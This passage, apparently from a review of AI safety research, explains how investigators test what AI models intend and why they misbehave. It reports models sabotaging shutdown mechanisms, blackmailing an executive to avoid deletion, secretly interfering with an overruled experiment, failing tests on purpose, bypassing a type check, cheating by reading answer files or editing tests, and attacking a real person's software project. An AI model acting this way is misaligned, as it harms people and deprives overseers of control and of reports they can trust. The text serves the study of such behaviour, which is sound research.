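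Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with more varied training in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). When the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training, the agent learned to collect coins placed anywhere in the level. It no longer ran to the end when the coin was nearby, so by the behavioural test it intended to get the coin.

Success rates alone would not have shown the difference as clearly. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always at the end got the moved coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The coin was often on the way, and the small advantage may have come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava. But Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than an agent that ignored it completely would have, so the coin may have influenced it slightly,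 which the test's yes-or-no answer would not show.

### Ambulances, bananas and explosives

Ward and colleagues applied the same test to GPT-4, a model from 2023. A user said they might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call emergency services and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This suggests that GPT-4 had intended its first answer to get the user to seek help.

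In another conversation, GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user's question already mentioned a banana, GPT-4 agreed that it was a great choice and gave no more hints. When the question mentioned an apple, it kept hinting. This control shows that mentioning just any fruit was not enough to change GPT-4's behaviour.

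Ward and colleagues then told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first tried to get the user to say "monkey", and moved on to "banana" once the user had done so. By the test, getting the user to say "monkey" was an intended means of getting them to say "banana".

The test gave a very different result when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, this result implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions so that the user would learn to make explosives.

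A better explanation is that the added sentence changed what GPT-4 understood about the request. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised the instructions as a recipe for C-4 until the user named the explosive. It would then resemble Louis, who didn't know the pedestrian was his uncle. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have understood the instructions from the start, but put more weight on avoiding harm once the user mentioned C-4. In that case, Ward and colleagues say, the translation may have been meant to teach the user. But the refusal doesn't show this, because something other than the guaranteed outcome could have caused it.

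A control like the apple sentence would help here. If GPT-4 also refused when the user named C-4 but claimed to know nothing about it, the name probably caused the refusal, not the user's knowledge. The ambulance conversation needs a control too, since a user who has called an ambulance may seem better able to follow medical advice.

This problem is probably common with language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that changing the context easily changes a model's beliefs, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to role-play. If an engineer told the coding agent that nobody was reviewing its actions, secrecy would be guaranteed, but the agent might also suspect a test.

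### Tests on newer models

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how the model GPT-OSS-20B navigated mazes drawn in text. In some mazes the model needed a key to open a door on the way to its goal, and it collected the key every time. When the researchers removed the door, the model had the access that the key had provided, but it still collected the key in 17% of runs. So it collected the key mainly, but not only, as a means to the goal. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

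They also tested whether the model's mistakes followed from false beliefs. They trained a separate small network to decode a map of the maze from the model's internal activity, and it got about 70% of the squares right. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze were best moves on the decoded map. An observer who judged those moves only against the real maze might have thought the model was not trying to reach the goal.

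*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) used a similar method to study why models avoid information. GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to decide whether to inspect safety evidence before launching a system. A successful launch earned 100 points and a failed one lost 150. Inspecting could reduce the score by up to 60 points, and in some versions it created a duty to fix any problem.

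Tafveez took cases in which a model had skipped the evidence and removed the drawbacks of inspecting one at a time, so that each change guaranteed one benefit of skipping. When inspecting no longer lost them points, the models changed their decision in 91% to 100% of cases. When they no longer had to fix problems, GPT-5.5 changed none of its 23 decisions and Sonnet 4.6 changed 8%, but o3 changed 64%. (Opus 4.8 had no suitable cases.) So most of these decisions to skip were about saving points, not avoiding responsibility. Because Tafveez chose cases where each change could matter, the percentages don't show how common either reason is overall.

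A separate experiment suggests that o3 was mostly protecting its points, not avoiding the duty as its other results seem to show. When inspecting was free but brought both a duty and a risk that the launch would be delayed or cancelled, o3 inspected in 40% of cases. When inspecting brought only the duty, it inspected in 86%. Guaranteeing both outcomes together would have hidden this difference. A realistic task has many more features that an investigator may need to change separately.

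### Measuring evidence of intention in a policy

If investigators have an agent's full policy and an accurate model of its environment, they can compare its behaviour with what an agent trying to cause the event would have done. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, calculate three probabilities of an event such as a crash: P under the agent's actual policy, P<sub>max</sub> under the policy most likely to cause the event, and P<sub>min</sub> under the one least likely to. They combine these into two measures:

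- scope of agency = P<sub>max</sub> − P<sub>min</sub>
- intention quotient = (P − P<sub>min</sub>) / (P<sub>max</sub> − P<sub>min</sub>)

Suppose a car could make the probability of a crash as high as 0.9 or as low as 0.1, and its policy makes it 0.7. Its scope of agency is 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8, and its intention quotient is (0.7 - 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.75. For a whole journey, the method averages the quotients and gives more weight to moments when the car had more control.

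In Cano Córdoba and colleagues' main example, a simulated car hits a pedestrian on a slippery road where a parked truck blocks the view. They count a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it, if the scope of agency is at least 0.5. The car's quotient was 0.73, but its scope of agency was only 0.18, because by then it could do little to change the result. They therefore varied the ice, the visibility and the pedestrian's caution. Over 21 scenarios, the car's quotient averaged 0.86 and its scope of agency 0.52, enough to count as evidence of intention. A second car, with a different policy, had a quotient of 0.14. A third car's quotient averaged 0.53 after 100 scenarios, which was inconclusive because it fell between the two thresholds.

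This method can separate agents that look identical in a single accident, but it doesn't separate intended outcomes from side effects. Bob could have made the destruction of Alice's car certain by lighting the fire, or impossible by doing nothing. He lit it, so his quotient for destroying the car is 1, even though he didn't care about the car. A scenario with the car on another street would help, because Bob could burn it there but wouldn't, so his quotient would be 0. The result therefore depends on which scenarios the investigators include. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't reveal what an agent believes, and claim only that it finds incomplete evidence of intention.

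### Agents that do not plan

Many agents trained by reinforcement learning are model-free. They learn by trial and error which action to take in each situation, and they act without predicting what the action will cause. It is therefore not obvious that they can intend anything.

In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that a model-free agent can act intentionally even though it does not plan. People perform many intentional actions out of habit, without planning them at the time. According to the legal philosopher Antony Duff, a person intends a result if they want it, believe their action might produce it, and act because of that belief. Ashton and Franklin suggest that the reward function can stand in for wanting. Training makes an action more likely because it led to reward, and this might stand in for the belief. They admit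 that this may stretch the idea of belief too far.

Under Duff's test of failure, an agent intends an effect if it would regard its action as a failure without that effect. Some model-free agents estimate how much reward they can expect from each situation, so a sudden drop in the estimate might count as disappointment. But the drop alone wouldn't show which missing outcome had caused it.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues hold that an agent with limited resources must plan to reach its goals, but they count reinforcement learning as implicit planning. Their disagreement with Ashton and Franklin is therefore partly about what to call planning. Ashton and Franklin conclude that a model-free agent may have intentions only when we consider it together with the environment that trained it.

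The granted-outcome test can be applied to an agent's training as well as to the finished agent, and the results can differ. If CoinRun's training had given the reward for the coin wherever the agent went, the agent would never have learned to run right. The coin therefore explains why training produced an agent that runs right. But the finished agent runs past the coin, so it isn't pursuing the coin. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward and colleagues' definition to a system's design, and counts an outcome as intentional if the algorithm is built the way it is in order to produce that outcome. By that standard, an outcome could be intentional even if the finished system doesn't pursue it.

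Language models show some signs of planning. Arghal and colleagues trained a separate network to predict GPT-OSS-20B's moves from the model's internal activity before the model began to reason. The network predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. Its accuracy for the next move rose from 41.5% before reasoning to 66.5% after.

In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) treat planning as something developers can limit. They propose scoring a system from 0 to 4 on each of purpose, foresight, acting on its own initiative, persistence and coherence, then averaging the scores to decide how much oversight it needs. They have not yet tested the method. They estimate that a hypothetical assistant for drafting contracts would score about 3, and suggest that a lawyer should approve its key clauses. The score measures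 how far a system behaves as if it has intentions, but not what those intentions are, so an assistant that secretly favoured the other party could also score 3.

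## Why a model misbehaved: shutdown, blackmail and shortcuts

In 2025, researchers reported that AI models had sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down, and that models in a simulated company had blackmailed a person to avoid shutdown. Both results looked like self-preservation. Other researchers then changed details of the tests to find out what caused the behaviour, much as Ward and colleagues guaranteed an outcome to test whether GPT-4 had intended it.

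### A shutdown notice before the work is finished

Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message told them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when instructed to allow a shutdown. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did the same less often.

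In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda looked for the cause. In their version, the model collects its problems one at a time and submits all its answers at the end. The shutdown notice comes with the third problem, so a model that obeys it never submits anything. They counted a run as compliant only if the model's next step after the notice was to ask for another problem. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage as resistance, so a model that looked through files before shutting down would pass Palisade's test but fail this one. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 1,000 runs of each version.

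| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| No warning about a shutdown | 7% |
| Warning that a shutdown notice may come and that Gemini must obey it | 84% |
| Clear statement that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a statement that a newer model will replace Gemini, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the notice comes after Gemini has submitted its answers | 100% |

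OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions.

The version in the last row is close to a granted-outcome test. Once Gemini has given its answers, staying on can't help it finish, and it shut down every time. So Gemini seems to have stayed on in the other versions in order to complete the maths. Its reasoning fits this explanation, because whenever it disobeyed after a warning, it wrote that it had to finish the task or at least save its progress.

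The new instructions stated the priority clearly, but they also told Gemini to keep asking for problems, because it had sometimes stopped doing anything in the belief that this was how to accept a shutdown. This second change may account for some of the rise from 84% to 100%. Perfect compliance in 1,000 runs is also compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and it is a poor guide to how well other wordings would work. When Palisade tried its own clearer instructions, resistance fell but did not disappear, and Google DeepMind also found Palisade's wording less effective when it ran its own test.

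Palisade's researchers and Google DeepMind both attribute most of the resistance to a drive to finish the task. Palisade's researchers say they never attributed it to a general wish to survive. Google DeepMind accepts that models may have a mild preference for staying on, but thinks the test is too sensitive to wording to measure it.

Some readers of the Google DeepMind post thought it had missed the point. One argued that if a model works out that shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, and acts on this, the same reasoning would lead it to resist control whatever its goal. In this reader's view, an explicit instruction outweighs that reasoning but doesn't remove it. One of the researchers replied that a model protecting a task it has just received is much less dangerous than one with a lasting goal of its own, because its user can tell it what takes priority. The reader answered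 that a system will still resist in every session if it reaches the same conclusion each time.

Both views predict every result in the table, so the experiment can't show which is right. A better test would use a goal that comes from training instead of the prompt. Another reader suggested this and expected resistance to appear even without conflicting instructions.

A third objection was that the warning in the second version wasn't very ambiguous. Someone taking a maths quiz who had been told to give up their pen if anyone came for it would not normally hide the pen. The researchers replied that Gemini often treated the whole situation as a puzzle, like a player in an escape room who is told that picking up the key will end the game. In 89% of the runs in which it disobeyed after a warning, Gemini raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge.

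### Blackmail in a simulated company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers in simulated companies. In the best-known scenario, a model learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. Models sometimes acknowledged that an action was unethical before taking it.

According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Hopman and colleagues later cut Claude Opus 4.1's rate of blackmail under threat of deletion from 86% to 18% by removing one instruction. The instruction told the model to consider how its situation affected its ability to keep pursuing its goals. A model that follows this instruction has to think of deletion as an obstacle, so the 86% rate is a bad measure of how often it would do so unprompted. But the drop doesn't show that the model had no wish to survive.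 It still blackmailed someone in 18% of runs, and the instruction might have brought out a motive that was already there.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested whether the statements about self-preservation in models' chains of thought lead to the blackmail. They took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four openly available models. They removed one sentence at a time and had the model continue from that point 100 times. If the same idea came back later, they removed it again, repeating this until it no longer appeared.

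Sentences about survival were the easiest to get rid of, disappearing after one to four removals. Removing them completely barely affected what the model did. Macar and colleagues measured a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003 between the two sets of outcomes. A change from a 50% to a 54% chance of blackmail would be a divergence of about 0.003. Sentences in which the model formed a plan had larger effects. Macar and colleagues infer that the remarks about survival are mostly rationalisations. That is a fair conclusion about the sentences, but a model could be influenced by the threat of shutdown without writing about it, and none of the four models was a Claude.

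By 2026 the original tests produced the behaviour much less often. *From 8B to Frontier* (2026) ran blackmail, espionage and murder scenarios on 22 models from nine developers, under five sets of instructions ranging from safety warnings to permission. It concluded that OpenAI and Anthropic had substantially reduced such behaviour in their latest models, though some of these models may behave better only because they recognise the test.

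Lynch, who led the original blackmail study, and colleagues later tested models in new scenarios. In one, an AI company's research agent objects to an experiment and its superiors overrule it. Gemini 3.1 Pro then interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Eleven other models each interfered openly in at least some runs, but only one interfered secretly, in one of 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank models, because they had adjusted the scenario to produce interesting failures in a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro.

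### Mistake or misalignment

The purpose of investigating such cases is to distinguish mistakes from misalignment, in which a system knowingly violates the user's intent. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls this work "model forensics", while *Model Incrimination* calls it "model incrimination".

A model that disables a shutdown mechanism to finish some maths is misaligned if it understands that the user has forbidden this, but has made a mistake if it thinks that getting past the mechanism is the puzzle. Gemini 3.1 Pro's secret interference is hard to see as a mistake. In the run that Lynch and colleagues describe most fully, the model wrote in its reasoning that the team would restart the experiment if it cancelled the job openly, so it would have to intervene subtly.

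Investigators start by reading many chains of thought for possible explanations. The chains of thought needn't be faithful accounts of the model's reasons, since at this stage they only supply ideas to test. The investigators then work out what each explanation predicts and change one feature of the task at a time. They also look for agreement among experiments that are unlikely to go wrong in the same way.

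Aditya and Gerson used this approach on DeepSeek R1, which deliberately failed an easy arithmetic test in 60.5% of runs. According to a document in the test environment, a model scoring above 50% would lose its skill through retraining and would not be deployed. The deliberate failures looked like self-preservation, but R1's reasoning showed a lot of confusion about whether the user wanted it to do badly. Aditya and Gerson therefore used two kinds of edit to make clear that the user did not want this. One edit moved the passage about retraining into a log of changes, where R1 could see that the threat was real but that the user had not meant to show it.

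With the clarifying edits combined, R1 failed on purpose in only 4.2% of runs, and o3's rate fell from 31.6% to zero. A model trying to protect itself would have had just as much reason to fail after the edits, so R1's failures were mostly mistakes, much like Gemini's resistance to shutdown.

### Kimi and the type errors

In another of these tests, Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had to add an automatic check to a software library and then save its work. The check looks for type errors, which are places where code uses the wrong kind of data, such as text in place of a number. The library already contained a great many of these errors, so the check blocked the save. Kimi could either fix them all or violate its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs.

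Its reasoning often included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, and sometimes a claim that its own approach was more proper than the user's. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* sets out what three explanations predict:

| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi wants to avoid effort | It bypasses the check less often when there are fewer errors | Confirmed |
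| Kimi wrongly thinks it should leave the errors alone | Asked about the case as an outsider, it sometimes advises leaving them | It never did |
| Kimi knows that the user would object | It tries to hide the bypass | No sign of this |

The first result alone would also fit a model that gives up when it expects to fail, since a library with fewer errors is easier to repair. Kimi's remarks about the amount of work make laziness more likely, and after further experiments *Model Incrimination* concludes that Kimi tends to choose the option that takes less work.

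To test for concealment, the investigators let Kimi choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. Only a broad review would catch the bypass. A model trying to hide the bypass should choose a narrow review more often after bypassing the check than after fixing the errors honestly, but Kimi did not.

A pass is stronger evidence that Kimi didn't know the user would object if the test was likely to catch a model that did know. Suppose an investigator starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that Kimi knew, and suppose a model that didn't know would always pass. If a model that knew would fail 90% of the time, a pass reduces the probability that Kimi knew to 0.1 / (0.1 + 1), or about 9%. If it would fail only 20% of the time, a pass reduces the probability only to 0.8 / (0.8 + 1), or about 44%.

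Nobody knows the right figure for Kimi. It might have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice of reviews, or been willing to take a shortcut but not to hide it. More runs would not help much, because any of these reasons would probably apply to every run. The investigators report no substantial evidence of misalignment and add that they could easily be wrong.

Researchers could find the missing figure by testing the method on models whose reasons are already known. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a rough version of this test, in which two models send money to the same wrong account. The account's address differs by one letter from that of the user's friend. One model has secret instructions to send the money there. The other is only doing its job, but researchers have replaced the friend's address with the wrong one everywhere it appears. A good investigation should incriminate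 only the first model.

### Kimi K2.5 and the funding email

Kimi K2.5, a later Moonshot model, had several reasons for warning investors about a client's mass surveillance. It warned them in 65% of runs, and in 35% after Aditya and Gerson removed the ethically troubling content, partly by having the product track vehicles instead of people. When they replaced the surveillance with routine business, Kimi gave no warnings, so something about the surveillance was responsible.

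The researchers also tested other possible motives one by one. A statement that investors faced no financial risk reduced the rate from 65% to 54%, and a statement that the client's operations were lawful reduced it to 56%. Telling Kimi that disclosure would probably put the company out of business reduced the rate only to 57%, so it wasn't trying to protect the company. The rate fell to about 3% only when several of the motives were removed together.

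Aditya and Gerson also changed who would receive the email and kept everything else the same:

| Recipient | Runs in which Kimi disclosed the abuses |
|---|---|
| Company board | 88% |
| New investors | 65% |
| Potential buyer of the company | 56% |
| Reporter | 29% |
| Licensing regulator | 23% |
| Internal newsletter | 16% |
| Landlords | 11% |

Kimi mostly told people who were about to make a financial decision and could lose money by not knowing, and Aditya and Gerson conclude that it was protecting the recipient. If it had only wanted to expose the abuses, it would have told the reporter and the regulator at least as often as the investors. The ethical content also had a large effect, which fits this conclusion if Kimi needed both a serious wrong and a recipient with something at stake. Part of the difference between recipients may come from what seemed relevant to each, since a letter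 to a landlord is an odd place to discuss a client's conduct.

The reasons also interacted. On its own, moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden only lowered the disclosure rate from 65% to 59%. With several other motives already removed, the same move lowered it from 18% to 13%. But when Aditya and Gerson had also removed a hint that the company was misleading its investors, the move lowered it from 19% to 3%. The country had mattered from the start, but changing it had little effect as long as Kimi had another sufficient reason to disclose. Alice's donation in the previous section had the same structure.

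Testing one feature at a time can therefore miss a real cause. Testing every combination soon requires many runs, because six features that can each be present or absent make 64 versions of the task. Investigators have to choose which combinations to try, and they will usually pick the ones that seem interesting under their current explanation.

### A model that gives the right answer when asked

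It is hard to tell a mistake from misalignment when a model's actions don't match its judgement. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to attack a real person's software project during a security test. The model had called the people it was attacking "personas", as though they were simulated, and if it believed they were, the attack was a mistake.

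*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by editing the summary of earlier work that the model relies on during long tasks. The investigators took the summary from just before the attack and added evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation or asked it about the situation.

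After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the scope of the test, but even with 16 additions it continued the attack in every run that Järviniemi and colleagues observed. When they then added a section telling it not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models compared also frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. For three of those five, however, the gap between their answers and their behaviour was no longer clear when the question was only whether the maintainer was real.

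Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the maintainer was simulated, and found none for the opposite conclusion. Random errors would probably have gone both ways. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model wrongly judged its chosen approach acceptable instead of weighing the evidence.

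It is unclear whether a model in this state knows that it is doing wrong. Mythos 5 had the evidence and drew the right conclusion when a question directed its attention to that evidence. But it frequently attacked without mentioning possible harm. It may have known and carried on, or never have put the facts together while it was working. The definitions of misalignment and mistake don't cover a system that would have known it was doing wrong if it had considered the question.

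The experiment's other result may matter more to a developer choosing a safeguard. Giving Mythos 5 more facts about the maintainer did not stop the attack, but a direct prohibition usually did. The prohibition still failed 3 times in 25, which is far too often for an action that harms people.

The gap between answers and actions also weakens one of the tests in the type-error case. Kimi K2 Thinking never advised leaving the errors alone when it considered the case as an outsider, and the investigators took this as evidence that, while working, it had not believed they should be left alone. But in another of Aditya and Gerson's tests, a number-guessing game, the same model often cheated by reading the answer from a file. Afterwards it called this legitimate about 80% of the time when asked about its own conduct, but never when asked about somebody else's. Its advice as an outsider may therefore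 be a poor guide to what it believed during the type-error task.

### What an edit really changes

An edit to a prompt may change more than the investigators intended, as with GPT-4 and the C-4 recipe. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns that an edit may also remove only part of the factor being tested. Both problems affect the funding email. After Aditya and Gerson removed the ethical content, Kimi still gave ethical reasons in 26% of its explanations, down from 84%, so the 30-point fall in disclosures may understate how much ethics mattered.

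Their attempts to separate law from ethics gave less clear results. In a variant where the company's product helped a government clear people from land it wanted to build on, a general assurance that everything was lawful reduced disclosures from 62% to 33%, while an assessment that cited particular laws reduced them only to 46%. Aditya and Gerson couldn't explain why the more detailed assessment had less effect. They checked Kimi's reasoning and found that both assessments usually led it to describe the operations as legal. This showed that the edits had changed the intended belief, but not what else they had changed.

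*Propensity Inference* (2026) ran into the same difficulty on a larger scale. It varied how effective a forbidden action would be and found only small effects on how often models took it. This counts against the idea that models misbehave because they have calculated the benefits. But the researchers did not know how well the models' beliefs about the action's effectiveness matched what the prompt was meant to convey. If the models ignored that part of the prompt, the small effects are not evidence about their motives.

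Editing a model's chain of thought can make a real cause of its behaviour look unimportant if the new text doesn't fit. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences of doubt or ethical concern into a model's reasoning, blackmail rates hardly changed, and the model often ignored the sentence or soon overrode it. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, and some stopped the blackmail completely.

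A positive result is usually easier to interpret than a negative one. If an explanation makes an unusual prediction, such as that the model will cheat less when there are fewer type errors, few rival explanations are likely to predict the same thing by chance. If the prediction fails, the explanation may be wrong or the experiment may be bad. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends changing one's mind very little after a failure unless there is good reason to think the test would have worked. That is sensible for a test nobody has tried before, but an investigator who applied the rule to every failed prediction could keep a favourite explanation indefinitely.

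### Apes and motives

Researchers similarly misread apes in the 1970s, when several groups tried to teach them sign language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird", some people thought she had invented a name for it, but she might have been signing about the water and then about the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had raised a chimpanzee called Nim, hoping to show that apes could form sentences. After studying video recordings, he concluded that Nim was largely responding to his teachers' prompts.

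In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) argue that research on scheming by AI models has repeated the mistakes of that period. They say researchers attribute human traits too readily, rely too much on anecdotes and lack a strong theory of what they are looking for. The first blackmail results are open to these criticisms. A transcript of a model threatening an executive is a memorable anecdote, like the story of Washoe and the swan. The instruction that Hopman and colleagues removed had prompted Opus 4.1, much as Nim's teachers had prompted Nim.

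Model forensics mostly avoids relying on anecdotes. Investigators can run the same model thousands of times from the same point and change a single sentence, which no one could do with a chimpanzee. They also use controls, such as a version of the funding email with nothing to disclose. The field has made less progress on theory. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* acknowledges that one part of a model might drive an action while another part represents the action as wrong. It therefore defines a motive only as a simple factor that helps explain behaviour across a variety of contexts. This definition is close to Dennett's view of belief, and it requires a supposed motive to predict something outside the case that suggested it.

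Some of the motives found so far may not pass that test. In one experiment, DeepSeek R1 found a note from an earlier copy of itself that had tampered with a test to prevent a military use of AI. R1 helped to conceal the tampering in 46.9% of runs, but in only 7.4% when the note came from a whistleblowing employee. Aditya and Gerson inferred that R1 wanted to act consistently with its earlier self. But R1 also concealed the tampering much less often when they deleted the note's last line, which expressed a hope that the reader would understand. DeepSeek V3.2 responded to combinations of author and reason so irregularly that they would have had little confidence in predicting its response to a new combination.

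The motive may also belong more to a particular run than to the model. Kimi K2.5 cheated at the number-guessing game in only 6 of 99 runs. When Aditya and Gerson had the model continue from the first paragraph of reasoning in one of those six runs, it cheated in 25 of 29 runs. That paragraph described the rules of the game and the limits on what the model could do, without mentioning cheating. An investigator who had studied only the runs that began this way would have wrongly concluded that Kimi K2.5 usually cheats at this game.

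## Changing a model's beliefs to reveal what it pursues

Investigators can't be sure what a model believes after they edit its prompt. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, instead changed models' beliefs by training them further, then checked whether the models' behaviour changed too. They wanted to distinguish a model that serves its developers from one that serves its grader. The two act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers trained models to believe that the grader and another party wanted different things.

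They compare the problem to that of a network that was supposed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but learned to recognise which hospital each image came from. This worked on its training data but would not work at other hospitals. Similarly, a model that tries to satisfy its grader may behave badly where nobody grades it, or where the grader is easy to fool.

### What counts as reward-seeking

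Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Their term "grader" also covers a monitor that watches the model after release. A high score alone doesn't make a model reward-seeking. The agent that crashed its boat around in circles for points in the game CoastRunners doesn't count, because it wasn't aware of a grader.

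Some models show the trait openly. The researchers asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, in a prompt that also included a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4. In tests designed to bring out such behaviour, two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but aimed their final action at satisfying the grader in 39% to 42%, so they seem to have sometimes acted on beliefs about the grader without writing them down.

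### Why the belief is trained in

The simplest experiment would be to tell the model in its prompt what the grader rewards, but the model may not believe this, since the claims are false and often strange, such as that OpenAI's leadership insists on a particular way of writing loops. The model may also recognise the claim as part of a test and do whatever it thinks the testers want. In one transcript, a model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that, so a model that pursues only approval can look loyal to users.

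Højmark and colleagues avoid this with synthetic document finetuning, which means training a model on invented documents until it treats their content as background knowledge. The method has four steps:

1. The researchers write several paragraphs describing a world in which the belief is true.
2. A language model extracts individual facts from the description.
3. The same language model expands these facts into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers.
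4. The model under study trains on the documents by predicting their text, much as it first learned from ordinary writing.

One of the documents is a transcript of a company meeting in which a speaker quotes OpenAI's chief executive on the importance of double quotation marks in code. The documents describe only what each party prefers, never how AI models respond, because a model could copy any behaviour they described.

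### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Python programmers can build a list in one line with a list comprehension, or step by step with a for-loop. Suppose the documents convince a model that its grader rewards comprehensions, and it starts to write more of them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too and be writing them for the users' sake.

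A model that learns what one party wants may infer that another party wants the same thing. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer, and it spoiled their early experiments. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU regulation that required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must want to comply with the regulation, and used comprehensions. Models like this one changed their behaviour by about the same amount whichever party the documents described, so the change didn't reveal whom they were trying to please. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the researchers' summary of the work, gives another possible explanation for the change, that reading so much about comprehensions simply made them more salient.

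The solution is to train two copies of the model on opposite conflicts and give both copies the same task:

| | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| What the documents imply the grader prefers | Comprehensions | Loops |
| What the documents imply users prefer | Loops | Comprehensions |
| What a model that follows the grader writes | Comprehensions | Loops |
| What a model that follows users writes | Loops | Comprehensions |

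The measure is the difference between the two copies:

grader gap = rate of comprehensions in copy A − rate of comprehensions in copy B

If copy A uses comprehensions 80% of the time and copy B 30% of the time, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with users would have a negative gap. If reading about comprehensions raised both rates by 10 percentage points, the gap would stay the same.

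The gap compares only the two parties named in the documents. A gap of zero could mean that the model cares about neither, or about both equally. Højmark and colleagues therefore tested every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and EU law, which they expected to matter least. They also repeated the experiment with two other coding-style choices, one between single and double quotation marks and the other between two ways of handling errors.

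The researchers average the logarithm of the odds instead of percentages. A rise from 98% to 99% adds only one percentage point but roughly doubles the odds, so percentages can make a strong effect look small when a model already does something almost every time.

### Models with known targets

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, with at least 280 samples for each rate, each version favoured the party it had been trained to please. The version trained to please the grader, for example, favoured the grader over users by 81 points.

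On three other sets of coding tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users when the two conflicted. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the version's training, not their measurement, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the extra training had moved it only part of the way towards users. This is plausible, since even before reading any documents, this version named users as its priority in response to only 82% of direct questions, while the other two versions named their own targets in response to 99% and 94%. Still, the result suggests that a change in a model's gap over training is better evidence than the size of the gap at one time.

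A second check used models that the researchers had not trained. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had rewarded versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 for passing automatic tests of their code, and both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues measured how strongly each model followed the grader's preference for comprehensions or loops, averaged over the grader's conflicts with the other three parties. With about 1,000 samples for each rate, the gap rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15.

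The documents never mentioned editing test files, so a habit of editing them would not by itself explain why the models changed how they wrote lists. The difference between the two models also matches Redwood Research's impression that gpt-oss-120b had taken to the cheating more strongly.

### Checkpoints of o3

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints of o3, which are copies saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run. The run aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. The researchers made 36 further copies of each checkpoint, to cover every pair of parties, every choice of style and both directions of conflict. They tested each copy on 14 sets of coding tasks, taking about 300 samples per set.

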